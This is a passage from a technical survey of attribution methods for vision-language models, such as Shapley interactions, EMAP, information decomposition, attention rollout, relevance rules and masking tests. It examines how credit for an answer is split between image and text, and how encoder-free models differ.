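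Different requirements lead to different credits. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use a rule with an adjustable weight p, the probability of keeping a token when they randomly mask parts of the input. Each player's credit is its own effect plus p times its interactions. In the cup example, the image's credit becomes 0.3p, which approaches 0 as p approaches 0, approaches 0.3 as p approaches 1, and equals Shapley's 0.15 at p = 0.5. Baniecki and colleagues prefer a large p because an image with most of its patches missing looks nothing like the images the model trained on. However, the credits for the cup add up to 0.9 only when p = 0.5.

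Hasić and colleagues avoid the choice by reporting all three terms. This seems the most honest option, but it doesn't give a single modality share, meaning the part of the total credit that goes to the image or to the text. For the cup, they would report 0% for the image, 67% for the text and 33% for the interaction, whereas Shapley values give 17% for the image and 83% for the text.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the convention. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses the standard Shapley interaction index, which gives 0.3 for the cup. *MultiSHAP* (2025) multiplies this index by one half, which gives 0.15.

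The image's share also depends on what counts as a player. Methods such as MM-SHAP compute a Shapley value for every token and then add up the values for the image. That total can be far from 0.15. Suppose eight patches make up the cup, and the question is a single player. If the extra 0.3 appears only when the question and all eight patches are present, the nine players share it equally, and the image's eight patches total 0.27. Suppose instead that any one patch is enough to show the colour. The patches then get credit for the 0.3 only if the question comes before all of them, which happens in one ninth of the possible orders, so the image's total is 0.03 and each patch gets about 0.004.

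Both of these imaginary models produce exactly the four scores in the table. Reading a word printed across the cup would resemble the first case, and naming the cup's colour would resemble the second. A heat map can therefore be faint over a large red object because the object's patches can substitute for one another.

### What "missing" means, and on what scale

Computing the question-only score requires choosing a replacement for the photograph, such as a grey rectangle, random noise or another photograph. Hasić and colleagues point out that the credits depend on this replacement. If it is a picture of a green cup, the score for "red" might drop to 0.05, and removing the original photograph would then lower the score by 0.85 instead of 0.3. Both figures are legitimate, but 0.3 compares the photograph with no information, while 0.85 compares it with contrary information.

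Hasić and colleagues deliberately choose contrary information, using generative models to search for nearby versions of the image and text that change a classifier's answer. They then mix the originals with these versions to get the four scores. In one of their examples, a classifier diagnoses a collapsed lung from an X-ray although the written report rules it out. The decomposition assigns 86.8% to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to the interaction. But the evidence in the image was a tube, and editing out the tube changed the diagnosis. A model can therefore have a large image share while relying on the wrong part of the image.

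The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the photograph and the question each add 1 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from 0. On that scale there is no interaction. Converted to probabilities, the scores are 0.50 with neither input, 0.73 with the photograph alone, 0.73 with the question alone and 0.88 with both, so the interaction is −0.08. Exponentiating the same log-odds gives a positive interaction. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) uses the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk because exponentiating would create interactions that the network never learned.

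Papers usually call a negative interaction "redundancy", as *TN-SHAP-G* does, but a ceiling on the score can also cause one. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which swaps sounds and images in questions about audio, reports negative interactions in every configuration it tests and notes that a saturating score would produce this pattern. A negative interaction also does not mean that the inputs conflict. In *Lluna* (2026), clinical records and brain scans both help in a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, but together they help less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is −0.174 nats (a unit of information).

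*Lluna* also warns that these values describe how one fixed model uses its inputs. A model trained without brain scans might have learned to extract more information from the clinical records.

### Taking the interaction out

A single answer about a cup is weak evidence of whether a model generally combines its inputs. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, studied this across a whole dataset. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a model's predictions with the closest predictions that contain no interaction between image and text.

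They call a model multimodally additive if its score is a function of the text plus a function of the image:

$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v).$$

Here v denotes an image, not the value of a game as before. An additive model can learn that a question about a cup favours "red" and that a reddish photograph does too, but not that a red patch supports "red" only when the question is about the object the patch belongs to.

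For N pairs of texts and images, EMAP runs the model on every text with every image, including the N² − N mismatched combinations. It then computes

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

The first term is this text's average score over all images, and the second is this image's average score over all texts. The third subtracts the overall average, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model in squared error over the N² combinations.

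A model might score two captions, "a red cup" and "a blue cup", against a photograph of each cup, giving 1 to matching pairs and 0 to mismatched pairs. The average score is ½ for each caption, for each photograph and overall, so the projection gives ½ + ½ − ½ = ½ to all four pairs. The projection removes all of the model's ability to match captions to photographs, because that ability depended entirely on the interaction between image and text.

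The difference between the original score and its projection has the same form as the interaction term for two players, except that an average over the dataset replaces the missing input.

If accuracy falls after the projection, the interactions were improving the model's predictions. Hessel and Lee checked this first on artificial data where the right answer depends on the product of the two inputs, then on two question-answering datasets balanced against text-only shortcuts, and finally on seven tasks built from social media posts without such balancing. The table shows some of the results, all of them accuracies except for the visual-role task, which uses an F1 score.

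| Task | Best model or model tested | Its additive projection | Constant answer or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| VQA v2.0 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Visual role of a tweet's image | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 64.2 | 64.1 | 50.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets, larger set | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |

LXMERT, the model used on the two question-answering sets, clearly depended on interaction between the image and the text. Its scores after the projection were close to the 44.3% and 41.1% that text-only models get, so language priors probably account for much of the additive part.

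The social media results are more surprising, because the projection barely lowered performance on six of the seven tasks. On the larger set of tweets, a model capable of interaction beat a linear one by 4.8 points, a gain researchers would normally credit to combining image and text. The projection kept all but 0.2 points of that gain. The better model could also combine features within the text, and the projection preserves those combinations. Where the projection didn't lower performance, a model and its projection chose the same label more than 95% of the time on average, about as often as two training runs with different random seeds.

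Hessel and Lee leave open whether such tasks are inherently additive. Their models may have lacked the data to learn interactions, or the separate processing of image and text may have been too weak to give them anything to combine. They also tested more than five million random logical functions of six yes-or-no variables, three from each input, and found that no additive function could reproduce any of them exactly.

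The N² runs are a practical obstacle, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs, and the mismatched pairs can be odd inputs that did not appear in the model's training. But the method doesn't depend on how the image enters the model. It would work unchanged on ViLT, which also chooses from a fixed list of answers.

### What later measurements found

InterSHAP, a later measure, reports the interaction as a percentage of the model's total behaviour. Its values tend to be low. The glioma study combined tissue images with gene data in four ways and found shares of 3.0 to 4.8%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) added a training objective that rewards interaction, which raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection test, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. These low values don't contradict the 30-point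 drop on VQA v2.0, because a tissue image can indicate a patient's risk without the gene data, but a model can't answer a question about a photograph from the photograph alone.

Large modern models have mostly undergone a different analysis, partial information decomposition. It measures how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about the model's answer across many examples, and divides the total into four parts:

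$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

X₁ is the image, X₂ the text and Y the answer. R is redundant information, which either input provides. U₁ is information that only the image provides, U₂ is information that only the text provides, and S is synergy, which only the combination provides. Interaction information, a simpler measure, equals R − S, so a value near zero could mean that both are small or that both are large and cancel. The decomposition separates R from S, but it requires a further definition of redundancy, so its results are partly a matter of convention.

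Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied information decomposition to 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. To get predictions from one input alone, they replaced the embeddings of the other with noise. On MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether objects are present, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. These models also lost more accuracy when the image was removed (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). On the other two benchmarks, which cover medical questions and relations between objects, the models relied more on information unique to the text. Synergy also differed between model families. On MMBench, it was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B.

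*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used closely related estimation methods and found broadly the same patterns with 20 models and six benchmarks.

Xiu and colleagues consistently found little information unique to the image, but that probably reflects the multiple-choice format. The answer is a letter, and the meaning of each letter is given in the text, so the image alone provides no basis for choosing one. In their worked question about a car and a window, the image-only runs gave all four letters a probability of 0.25. The zero for "photograph only" in the cup example has the same cause.

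Fuyu-8B was the only encoder-free model among the 26. Xiu and colleagues excluded it and InstructBLIP, which has an encoder, from their comparison of model families as outliers. Both models tend to reply in free-form text when asked for a single letter, and the accuracy score counts that as wrong. Because the only encoder-free model is old and often doesn't follow the answer format, the study can't show whether omitting the encoder changes synergy.

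### What changes without an encoder

Everything so far applies to any model with two inputs. The architecture matters when crediting particular tokens, or when trying to separate recognising the image from understanding the question. The comparison below is an inference from the models' designs, except where it cites a study.

| Difficulty for attribution | Region features | Encoder and connector | Raw patches |
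|---|---|---|---|
| Joint credit has no unique split | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image tokens lack object names | No, but the names are guesses | Yes | Yes |
| One object covers many tokens | Less often | Yes | Yes |
| A token arrives with information from elsewhere in the image | Yes, from around the box | Yes, from the whole image | No |
| An earlier network can misrecognise an object | Yes | Yes | No |
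| The text can influence visual processing from the start | No | No | Yes, if the mask allows it |
| No boundary between seeing and reading | No | No | Yes |

The lack of object names puts encoder-free models at a disadvantage only in comparison with models that use object detectors. LLaVA's visual tokens have no names either, and a cup covers several of them too. An encoder may even make the problem of substitutes worse. If it copies information about the cup into dozens of tokens, any of them might supply the colour, and each one gets less Shapley credit.

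The best argument for raw patches is locality. In ViLT, each visual token starts out with the pixels of its own patch only. If p stands for a patch's pixels and x for its token,

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j}=0\quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

In LLaVA the corresponding derivative is generally not zero, because the encoder's self-attention has already mixed the patches. Deleting the token at the cup's position from LLaVA's sequence may leave information about the cup's colour in neighbouring tokens, and may also remove information about the table. Deleting a patch token from ViLT removes only that patch.

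Experiments on this point are scarce. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports an analogous result in models that process sound and video. Blocking attention among the audio tokens inside the language model hardly changed the answers, but blocking attention between video frames did change them. The paper's explanation is that the audio encoder had probably already mixed information across time, while the frames had not yet exchanged any. If that is right, an analysis of the language model alone will miss mixing done in an encoder. However, the experiment compared audio with video frames, so it does not directly test mixing among patches within one picture.

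The advantage of locality is also limited to methods that score or remove tokens, and it lasts only until the first attention layer. Methods that change pixels don't need it. Anyone studying LLaVA can black out the cup's pixels before the encoder runs and credit the effect to those pixels, whatever the encoder does with them. Mono-InternVL weakens the advantage further by including a thumbnail that repeats the whole picture.

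An attribution method that starts from a detector's region features can also miss the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector's box around the cup includes part of a red napkin, and the region feature encodes "red" because of the napkin. The method will credit the cup's box, and the map will look right even though the detector used the wrong pixels. In an encoder-free model, recognition happens inside the shared layers, so a method that traces the output back to patches could detect the same error.

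VisualBERT, which uses a visual encoder, also combines words and image regions in its first shared layer, but by then a detector has already found objects such as a cup. ViLT's first layers have to work out which patches form a cup while also mixing in the question, using the same weights for both. If the image comes before the question, a strictly causal mask prevents the question from affecting the patch representations. Gemma 4 12B's layout puts the text first, so the question can affect them even with such a mask. Measuring how much it does so requires experiments on the model's internal activations.

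The lack of a boundary between image processing and text processing is the difficulty most clearly specific to encoder-free designs. With LLaVA, a researcher can check whether the encoder's output contains the cup's colour, and so find out whether a wrong answer began with the encoder or with the language model. ViLT has no layer where image processing is guaranteed to be complete before the text comes in.

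A boundary also reduces the computation experiments need. Baniecki and colleagues study models like CLIP, which process image and text in separate networks and compare them only at the end. With 100 masked images and 100 masked texts, they can get 10,000 scores from 200 passes through the networks, and they report speed-ups of 5 to 20 times over the usual Shapley-based calculation. LLaVA can reuse the encoder's output but has to run its language model for each combination. A bidirectional encoder-free model like ViLT has to process all 10,000 pairs from the first layer. A causal encoder-free model can store its results for whichever input comes first and reuse them with every altered version of the other.

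## Attention maps and relevance scores

Computing Shapley values requires many runs of the model, but a single run produces an attention weight for every pair of tokens in every layer. Researchers have therefore long tried to use those weights instead to estimate how much each input contributed to the output.

### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest heat map averages the last layer's attention weights over the heads and colours each image token by the weight it gets from the position where the model produces its answer. If that position gives a patch of the cup a weight of 0.3, the patch appears bright.

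The attention weight measures how much of the patch's value vector is added to the answer's vector. It doesn't measure what the value vector contains or whether adding it makes "red" more or less likely. By the last layer, the vector at the cup's position also contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on it may reflect information from the napkin. Some tokens, called sinks, receive high attention weights but hold little information about the image.

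Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to follow information through all the layers. It starts with a matrix R that gives each token full credit for itself and nothing else (the identity matrix). Each layer then updates R with its attention matrix A, averaged over the heads. Apart from a rescaling of the rows, the update is

$$R \leftarrow R + A\,R.$$

The first R represents the old vector, which every layer keeps, and AR represents what attention adds to it. If "colour" attends to the cup in layer 3 and the answer position attends to "colour" in layer 7, the multiplication gives the cup credit for contributing to the answer.

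Rollout still counts all attention as support for an answer, even contributions against it, so relevance that should cancel out accumulates from layer to layer. The calculation also doesn't use the answer, so rollout produces the same map for "red" as for "blue".

### Chefer's relevance rules

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, kept the shape of this update and replaced the attention matrix. Their version is

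$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right],\qquad \nabla A=\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R.$$

Here y_t is the score of the answer being explained, and ∇A is the gradient of y_t with respect to the attention weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative results to zero, and 𝔼_h averages over the heads. A head whose attention has no effect on the score for "red" contributes zero to this average, however strong that attention is.

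A sequence of four tokens is enough to show the update at work: the class token from which the model reads its answer, the word "colour", a patch of the cup and a patch of the table. Suppose there are two layers, with these (invented) non-zero entries in Ā:

- Layer 1: "colour" draws 0.4 from the cup. The cup draws 0.1 from "colour" and 0.2 from the table.
- Layer 2: the class token draws 0.5 from "colour" and 0.1 from the cup.

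After both updates, R looks like this. Each row belongs to a receiving token and each column to a source.

| | Class token | "colour" | Cup | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class token** | 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **"colour"** | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Cup** | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Table** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The class token's row is the explanation of the answer. The cup's score of 0.30 in that row consists of 0.10 that came directly from the cup and 0.20 that came through the word (0.5 × 0.4). A map of the last layer alone would have missed the 0.20.

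In a single-stream model, each row of attention covers both text and image tokens, so a single relevance matrix and a single rule can track influence between all tokens, including from image to text. The matrix has four blocks. When the text tokens come first, the upper right block holds the image's influence on the text, and the lower left block holds the text's influence on the image. The other two blocks hold the influence of text tokens on each other and of image tokens on each other. If the image comes first instead and the model uses a causal mask, the block for the text's influence on the image is all zeros.

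LXMERT needs more bookkeeping because its words and boxes attend to one another only in separate cross-attention steps. Chefer and colleagues keep the four blocks as separate matrices. If q is one side and k the other, self-attention within q updates both what q took from itself and what it had already taken from k:

$$R^{qq}\leftarrow R^{qq}+\bar A R^{qq},\qquad R^{qk}\leftarrow R^{qk}+\bar A R^{qk}.$$

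When q draws on k by cross-attention, the rules are

$$R^{qk}\leftarrow R^{qk}+(\bar R^{qq})^{T}\bar A\,\bar R^{kk},\qquad R^{qq}\leftarrow R^{qq}+\bar A R^{kq}.$$

The factor with kk accounts for the mixing between boxes that happens before a word attends to them. The last rule covers indirect influence, where a word influences a box and that box later influences another word. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values tiny compared with the 1 that each token starts with, so the method subtracts that 1, rescales each remaining row to sum to 1, and adds the 1 back. The bars over R mark this correction.

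### What the perturbation tests found

To test the rules, Chefer and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from the VQA validation set. They removed image tokens step by step in one test and words in another, measuring accuracy as they went. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the removal.

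| Model and tokens removed | Order of removal | Better | Raw attention | Rollout | Chefer's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | Highest first | Lower | 54.17 | 57.23 | 51.10 |
| LXMERT, image | Lowest first | Higher | 61.34 | 58.64 | 63.24 |
| LXMERT, text | Highest first | Lower | 32.56 | 39.29 | 21.61 |
| LXMERT, text | Lowest first | Higher | 38.32 | 32.05 | 48.70 |
| VisualBERT, image | Highest first | Lower | 50.85 | 58.41 | 49.90 |
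| VisualBERT, image | Lowest first | Higher | 67.68 | 67.44 | 68.40 |
| VisualBERT, text | Highest first | Lower | 36.52 | 40.77 | 31.66 |
| VisualBERT, text | Lowest first | Higher | 46.99 | 40.93 | 52.79 |

The new rules beat raw attention and rollout in all eight rows. An earlier method by the same group, which requires custom code for every layer of the network, came within about three points of the new rules in every row and did slightly better in one.

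The advantage is large for the words but small for the image tokens, where it is less than one point on VisualBERT. The language prior must be part of the reason, because the question stays intact as boxes are removed and the model can often still guess the answer. Overlapping boxes can also substitute for one another. When the lowest-scoring boxes were removed first, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after losing more than 80% of its 36 boxes, which left about seven.

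These tests rank image tokens against image tokens and words against words, so they don't show that the two kinds of score are comparable. In the example above, the class token's row gives 0.32 to the two patches and 0.51 to the word, but the method doesn't justify reading these scores as a modality share of 39% for the image. The numbers in R don't add up to the score for "red" or to any other fixed total, and the method sets everything that counted against the answer to zero.

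VisualBERT and LXMERT both take region features as input, so the nearest thing to an encoder-free model in the paper is a plain vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs from raw patches, without any text. When the highest-scoring patches were removed first, the area was 17.32 for Chefer's rules, 20.05 for rollout and 23.99 for raw attention. When the lowest-scoring were removed first, it was 54.61, 53.10 and 45.55. Rollout therefore did better than raw attention here, although it did worse in every row of the table. One possible reason is that a region feature already describes an object when it enters the first layer, while a raw patch acquires its meaning over many layers, which a map of the last layer doesn't show. If so, following information through all the layers should matter more in ViLT than in VisualBERT, but this is only one comparison, and the models in it also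 differ in task and training.

### ViLT's own heat maps

ViLT came with a different kind of map. Kim and colleagues treat the match between a sentence and a photograph as a transport problem. Each word has a pile of mass to send to the patches, and moving mass from word i to patch j costs more the less their vectors resemble each other. The transport plan T is the cheapest way to move everything:

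$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c(w_i,v_j)\quad\text{with fixed totals for each word and each patch.}$$

ViLT's last layer outputs a vector w for each word and a vector v for each image patch. A transport plan assigns mass from the words to the patches. The alignment term in ViLT's training is the distance between each w and v, weighted by the mass moved between them and summed over all pairs. ViLT's code approximates this sum in 50 steps and multiplies it by 0.1. To draw a heat map for "cup", the code runs 1,000 steps and makes each patch more opaque the more mass it receives from that word.

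The resulting map aligns words with places in the image. It doesn't explain the model's answer, because the calculation doesn't use the answer. The map for "cup" is the same whether one asks why the model chose "red" or why it rejected "blue".

A stronger objection is that the transport plan compares the patch vectors that come out of ViLT's last layer, which don't affect the answer. The classifier takes only the first position's vector from that layer as input, so replacing all these patch vectors with zeros would leave every answer unchanged. The plan can still be informative, since patch vectors from earlier layers did feed into the answer, but it can't show that they did.

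Another weakness is that the maps will usually highlight a few patches even for a word that matches nothing in the photograph. All of a word's mass has to go somewhere, and the program rescales the values for each word separately before showing those from one to three standard deviations above that word's average. Kim and colleagues present the maps as illustrations and do not test whether the highlighted patches affect the output.

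### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also fail to show which input drove the output. Suppose the score for "red" rises as the cup gets redder, but levels off once the cup is half as red as it is in the photograph. In the photograph itself, making the cup slightly redder doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the redness determined the answer.

Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, to the real input. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, write the credit for the k-th number in the vector of token t as

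$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,k}=(e_{t,k}-e'_{t,k})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial e_{t,k}}\,d\alpha .$$

F is the score to be explained, x the real input and x′ the baseline, while e and e′ are the corresponding numbers in the token's vector. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from baseline to real. A token's credit is the sum over its numbers, and the credits have a property called completeness:

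$$\sum_t \mathrm{IG}_t = F(x)-F(x').$$

If "red" scores 0.9 on the real input and 0 on the baseline, the credits sum to 0.9, as Shapley values would.

The choice of baseline therefore matters as much here as the replacement for a missing input does with Shapley values. The factor in front of the integral also gives zero credit to anything that is the same in the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black patch has the same embedding in ViLT in both images, so it gets zero credit. A map for the question "What colour is the cat?" would then leave out a black cat. In an encoder-based model, the vector at the cat's position also depends on the rest of the photograph, so it can differ from the baseline and receive some credit.

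Jiang and colleagues used the method in a study of irrelevant pictures. They asked five vision-and-language models to rate how concrete English words are, from 1 to 5, while showing a picture retrieved for each word. The pictures tended to raise the ratings, although the task was to rate the word alone. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model with a visual encoder, a picture from ImageNet raised the typical error on abstract words from 0.77 to 1.07 and lowered it on concrete words from 1.14 to 0.82. In a related test on how easily words evoke mental images, 50 people also gave higher ratings when they saw pictures, but their accuracy fell less.

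The team computed integrated gradients for one word, "nature", under four conditions. The baseline paired a black image with padding tokens in place of the prompt. Human raters had rated the word 2.92.

| Picture shown | Model's rating | Share of attribution on image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 3 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 7.8% |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 9.9% |

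The image's share rises with the error, as expected if the photograph misled the model. But the image's share was still less than a tenth, even though replacing a white square with a photograph changed the rating by half the scale.

How the shares are computed probably explains some of this. Jiang and colleagues drop the signs of the credits before adding them up, but completeness holds only for the signed values. Suppose the image tokens have a credit of +4 and two groups of words have credits of +50 and −50. The words cancel, so the image accounts for the entire difference from the baseline, yet its share is only 4 out of 104. The output being explained also changes between rows, from the score for "3" to the score for "5".

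This result comes from one word, one prompt and one baseline, and the program approximated the integral in eight steps. It works as an illustration, which is how Jiang and colleagues present it. It is weak evidence about how much of an answer comes from the image, and a share of 8% doesn't mean that the image hardly mattered.

### Explaining generated text

A model that writes whole sentences produces a score for every word, so there is no longer a single number to explain.

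Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, noticed that earlier words contaminate the maps of later ones. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the ordinary map for "fork" also lights up the plate. Their starting point is the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary. Normally the model applies it at the position where it is about to write. The Token Activation Map (TAM) applies the column w for the chosen word at every image position instead:

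$$A_{\text{fork}}=\bigl[F^{v}w_{\text{fork}}\bigr]^{+},$$

where the rows of F^v are the final vectors of the visual tokens. The method then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for all earlier words, with more weight for words related to "fork", and smooths out isolated specks.

Li and colleagues scored the maps by their overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, the overlap for object words rose from 21.2% to 27.4%. A second score, which is higher when maps stay dark for words such as "the", rose from 51.9% to 68.4%.

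These tests measure whether a map highlights what a person would expect (plausibility), not whether it shows what the model used (faithfulness). If a model guessed "fork" because it saw a plate, a map highlighting the fork would score better than one highlighting the plate, even though the model relied on the plate.

The objection to ViLT's heat maps also applies to TAM. The final vectors at the image positions have no influence on the words the model writes, because those words depend on the final vector at the last position. If the image comes before the question under a causal mask, the vectors at the image positions are also the same for every question, so the map for "fork" can vary with the question only through the subtraction.

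Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests don't work on generated text. If part of the image is missing, the model writes a different sentence, which may not contain the word to be explained. One solution is to keep the original response fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it as the image deteriorates. The next two methods were tested this way. However, at each step the model also receives the original response up to that point. The word "badge" is fairly likely after "the officer is wearing a" even without an image, so the test probably understates what the image contributed to later words.

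*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) adapts Chefer's rules to long answers. It gives more weight to later layers and to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It computes a map for each generated token, then averages the maps, favouring tokens that relate to the prompt and that the model predicted with high confidence. Shen tested it on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has more than 60 layers, and compared the maps with ones people had made of where they looked to answer the same questions. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring patches first, and the insertion test restores them first to a blurred image. The scores below cover the first 30% of patches.

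| Source of the map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Chefer's rules, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer's rules, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Chefer's rules beat raw attention on the 12 layers of VisualBERT, but here they do worse than raw attention when applied through every layer. Restricting them to the last 12 layers recovers most of the loss. GLIMPSE uses all the layers, but its weights grow exponentially with depth. With the best-scoring setting, the formula puts about 91% of this depth weight on the last 12 of 64 layers. When Shen removed the depth weighting, the correlation with human maps fell from 0.250 to −0.167, so GLIMPSE's agreement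 with those maps seems to come mostly from favoring late layers.

Most surprisingly, the maps in the last row, which people made without any access to the model, predicted its behaviour better than any method that used the model's internals. A method can therefore score well on such a test by finding the object that the question is about, which any competent model would have to use. The test only partly measures whether a method can show what this particular model did, which is harder.

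In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods tend to rank text above the image when they score both together. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two of these methods had no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Punctuation marks and the letters of the answer options made up much of the top ten.

Their method, VTRACE, works in three stages:

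1. It measures how much each token contributes to each later token, after subtracting the average contribution of all tokens of the same kind. An image patch gets credit only for what distinguishes it from other patches.
2. It adds up all the routes from one token to another through the tokens in between. If Ŵ holds the direct contributions and γ discounts longer routes, the sum has a closed form:

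$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I.$$

3. It rescales the image scores so that the totals for image and text match the Shapley shares of the two inputs, which it estimates by masking the image, the prompt and both.

The second stage matters when the model reasons at length before it answers. In one case, the evidence was a police officer's cap, which ranked 164th out of 176 image patches by direct contributions alone, 51st by the single strongest route, and second by the sum of all routes. The sum is approximate because it averages the contributions over layers, which discards their order. It therefore includes some routes that information can't take, such as a step in layer 30 followed by one in layer 3.

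The third stage uses the same formula as the two-player example with the cup. The modality share therefore comes from a masking experiment and depends on its conventions, while the tracing only divides that share among the tokens.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. When they removed image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average deletion score was 18% lower than the best alternative's, and its insertion score was 7% higher. Leaving out the indirect routes lowered the joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470. Leaving out the rescaling that corrects for modality lowered it only to 0.602, although that correction seems the most important part for comparing image and text.

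Rankings among the older methods also vary between tests. Rollout was close to useless in Shen's tests. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, it had the second-best insertion score for image tokens (0.627, against 0.665 for VTRACE), but its deletion score ranked sixth out of eight.

### Moving these methods to raw patches

| Method | Models tested | Type of test |
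|---|---|---|
| Chefer's rules | VisualBERT, LXMERT, an object detector, a vision transformer | Removing tokens; outlining objects |
| ViLT's heat maps | ViLT | Example pictures |
| Integrated gradients, as used by Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | One word |
| TAM | Seven models from the Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 families | Overlap with outlined objects |
| GLIMPSE | Qwen2.5-VL | Human maps; deletion and insertion |
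| VTRACE | Qwen3-VL (two sizes), InternVL3.5 | Deletion and insertion |

ViLT is the only encoder-free model in the table, and its maps are the only ones that have not been tested. The plain vision transformer also reads raw patches, but it has no text input that could also influence its output.

Chefer's rules would run unchanged on ViLT, as they do on VisualBERT, and each image column of R would refer to one square of pixels. One could also carry the rules back through the layers of LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, to its patches, because CLIP is a transformer too. This isn't possible with the convolutional detector in front of VisualBERT.

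The blocks of the matrix would mean something different for Gemma 4 12B because its standard layout puts the text first. The question's part of the image-to-text block is therefore empty, and the text-to-image block shows where the question affected the processing of the cup. In most layers, attention is local, so a distant patch can affect the answer only through tokens in between. A raw attention map from one of those layers would show such a patch as dark even if it mattered a lot.

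GLIMPSE's heavier weighting of late layers is riskier. In Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder has recognised the cup before the first shared layer, so ignoring the early layers may lose little. An encoder-free model recognises the cup in its early layers. A method that gives them almost no weight would in effect start from vectors that already mix information from many patches, losing the locality of raw patches.

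## Removing or altering the image and the text

Researchers can also change the photograph or the question, run the model again, and compare the outputs, while leaving the model's internals alone. This works for models with or without a visual encoder. The results depend on what replaces the removed input and how researchers score the changes in the output, but not on which layers a method weights most heavily.

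### Hiding one input while predicting the other

Models of the region-feature era learned partly by filling in hidden words and naming hidden image regions. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) reused both tasks as tests. In the first, a model fills in a hidden phrase such as "a red cup" given the whole image, the image without the regions that show the cup, or no image. In the second, it names the object in a hidden region given the whole caption, the caption without the phrase that describes the object, or no caption.

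Frank and colleagues tested five models, including LXMERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five had been trained on the same captions, with 36 boxes per image from the same detector. The test photographs came from a dataset in which people had linked phrases to boxes by hand. To remove a box, the researchers replaced its feature vector with the average vector over the dataset, which closely resembles an ordinary input but carries no information about the photograph.

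Removing the image made the five models up to 25% worse at predicting words. Removing the caption made them only 1% to 10% worse at predicting image regions, and removing just the matching phrase, 0.5% to 3% worse. So the models used the image to predict words far more than they used words to interpret the image. The percentages refer to two different losses, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the asymmetry appeared in all five models.

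The likely cause is the detector, which supplied the "correct" object class for each hidden box and whose labels turned out to be much noisier than expected. If the detector labels one cup a vase and the next a bowl, the word "cup" in the caption is little help in predicting the label. Frank and colleagues also varied the loss function, the starting weights and the masking, but none of these changed the result much.

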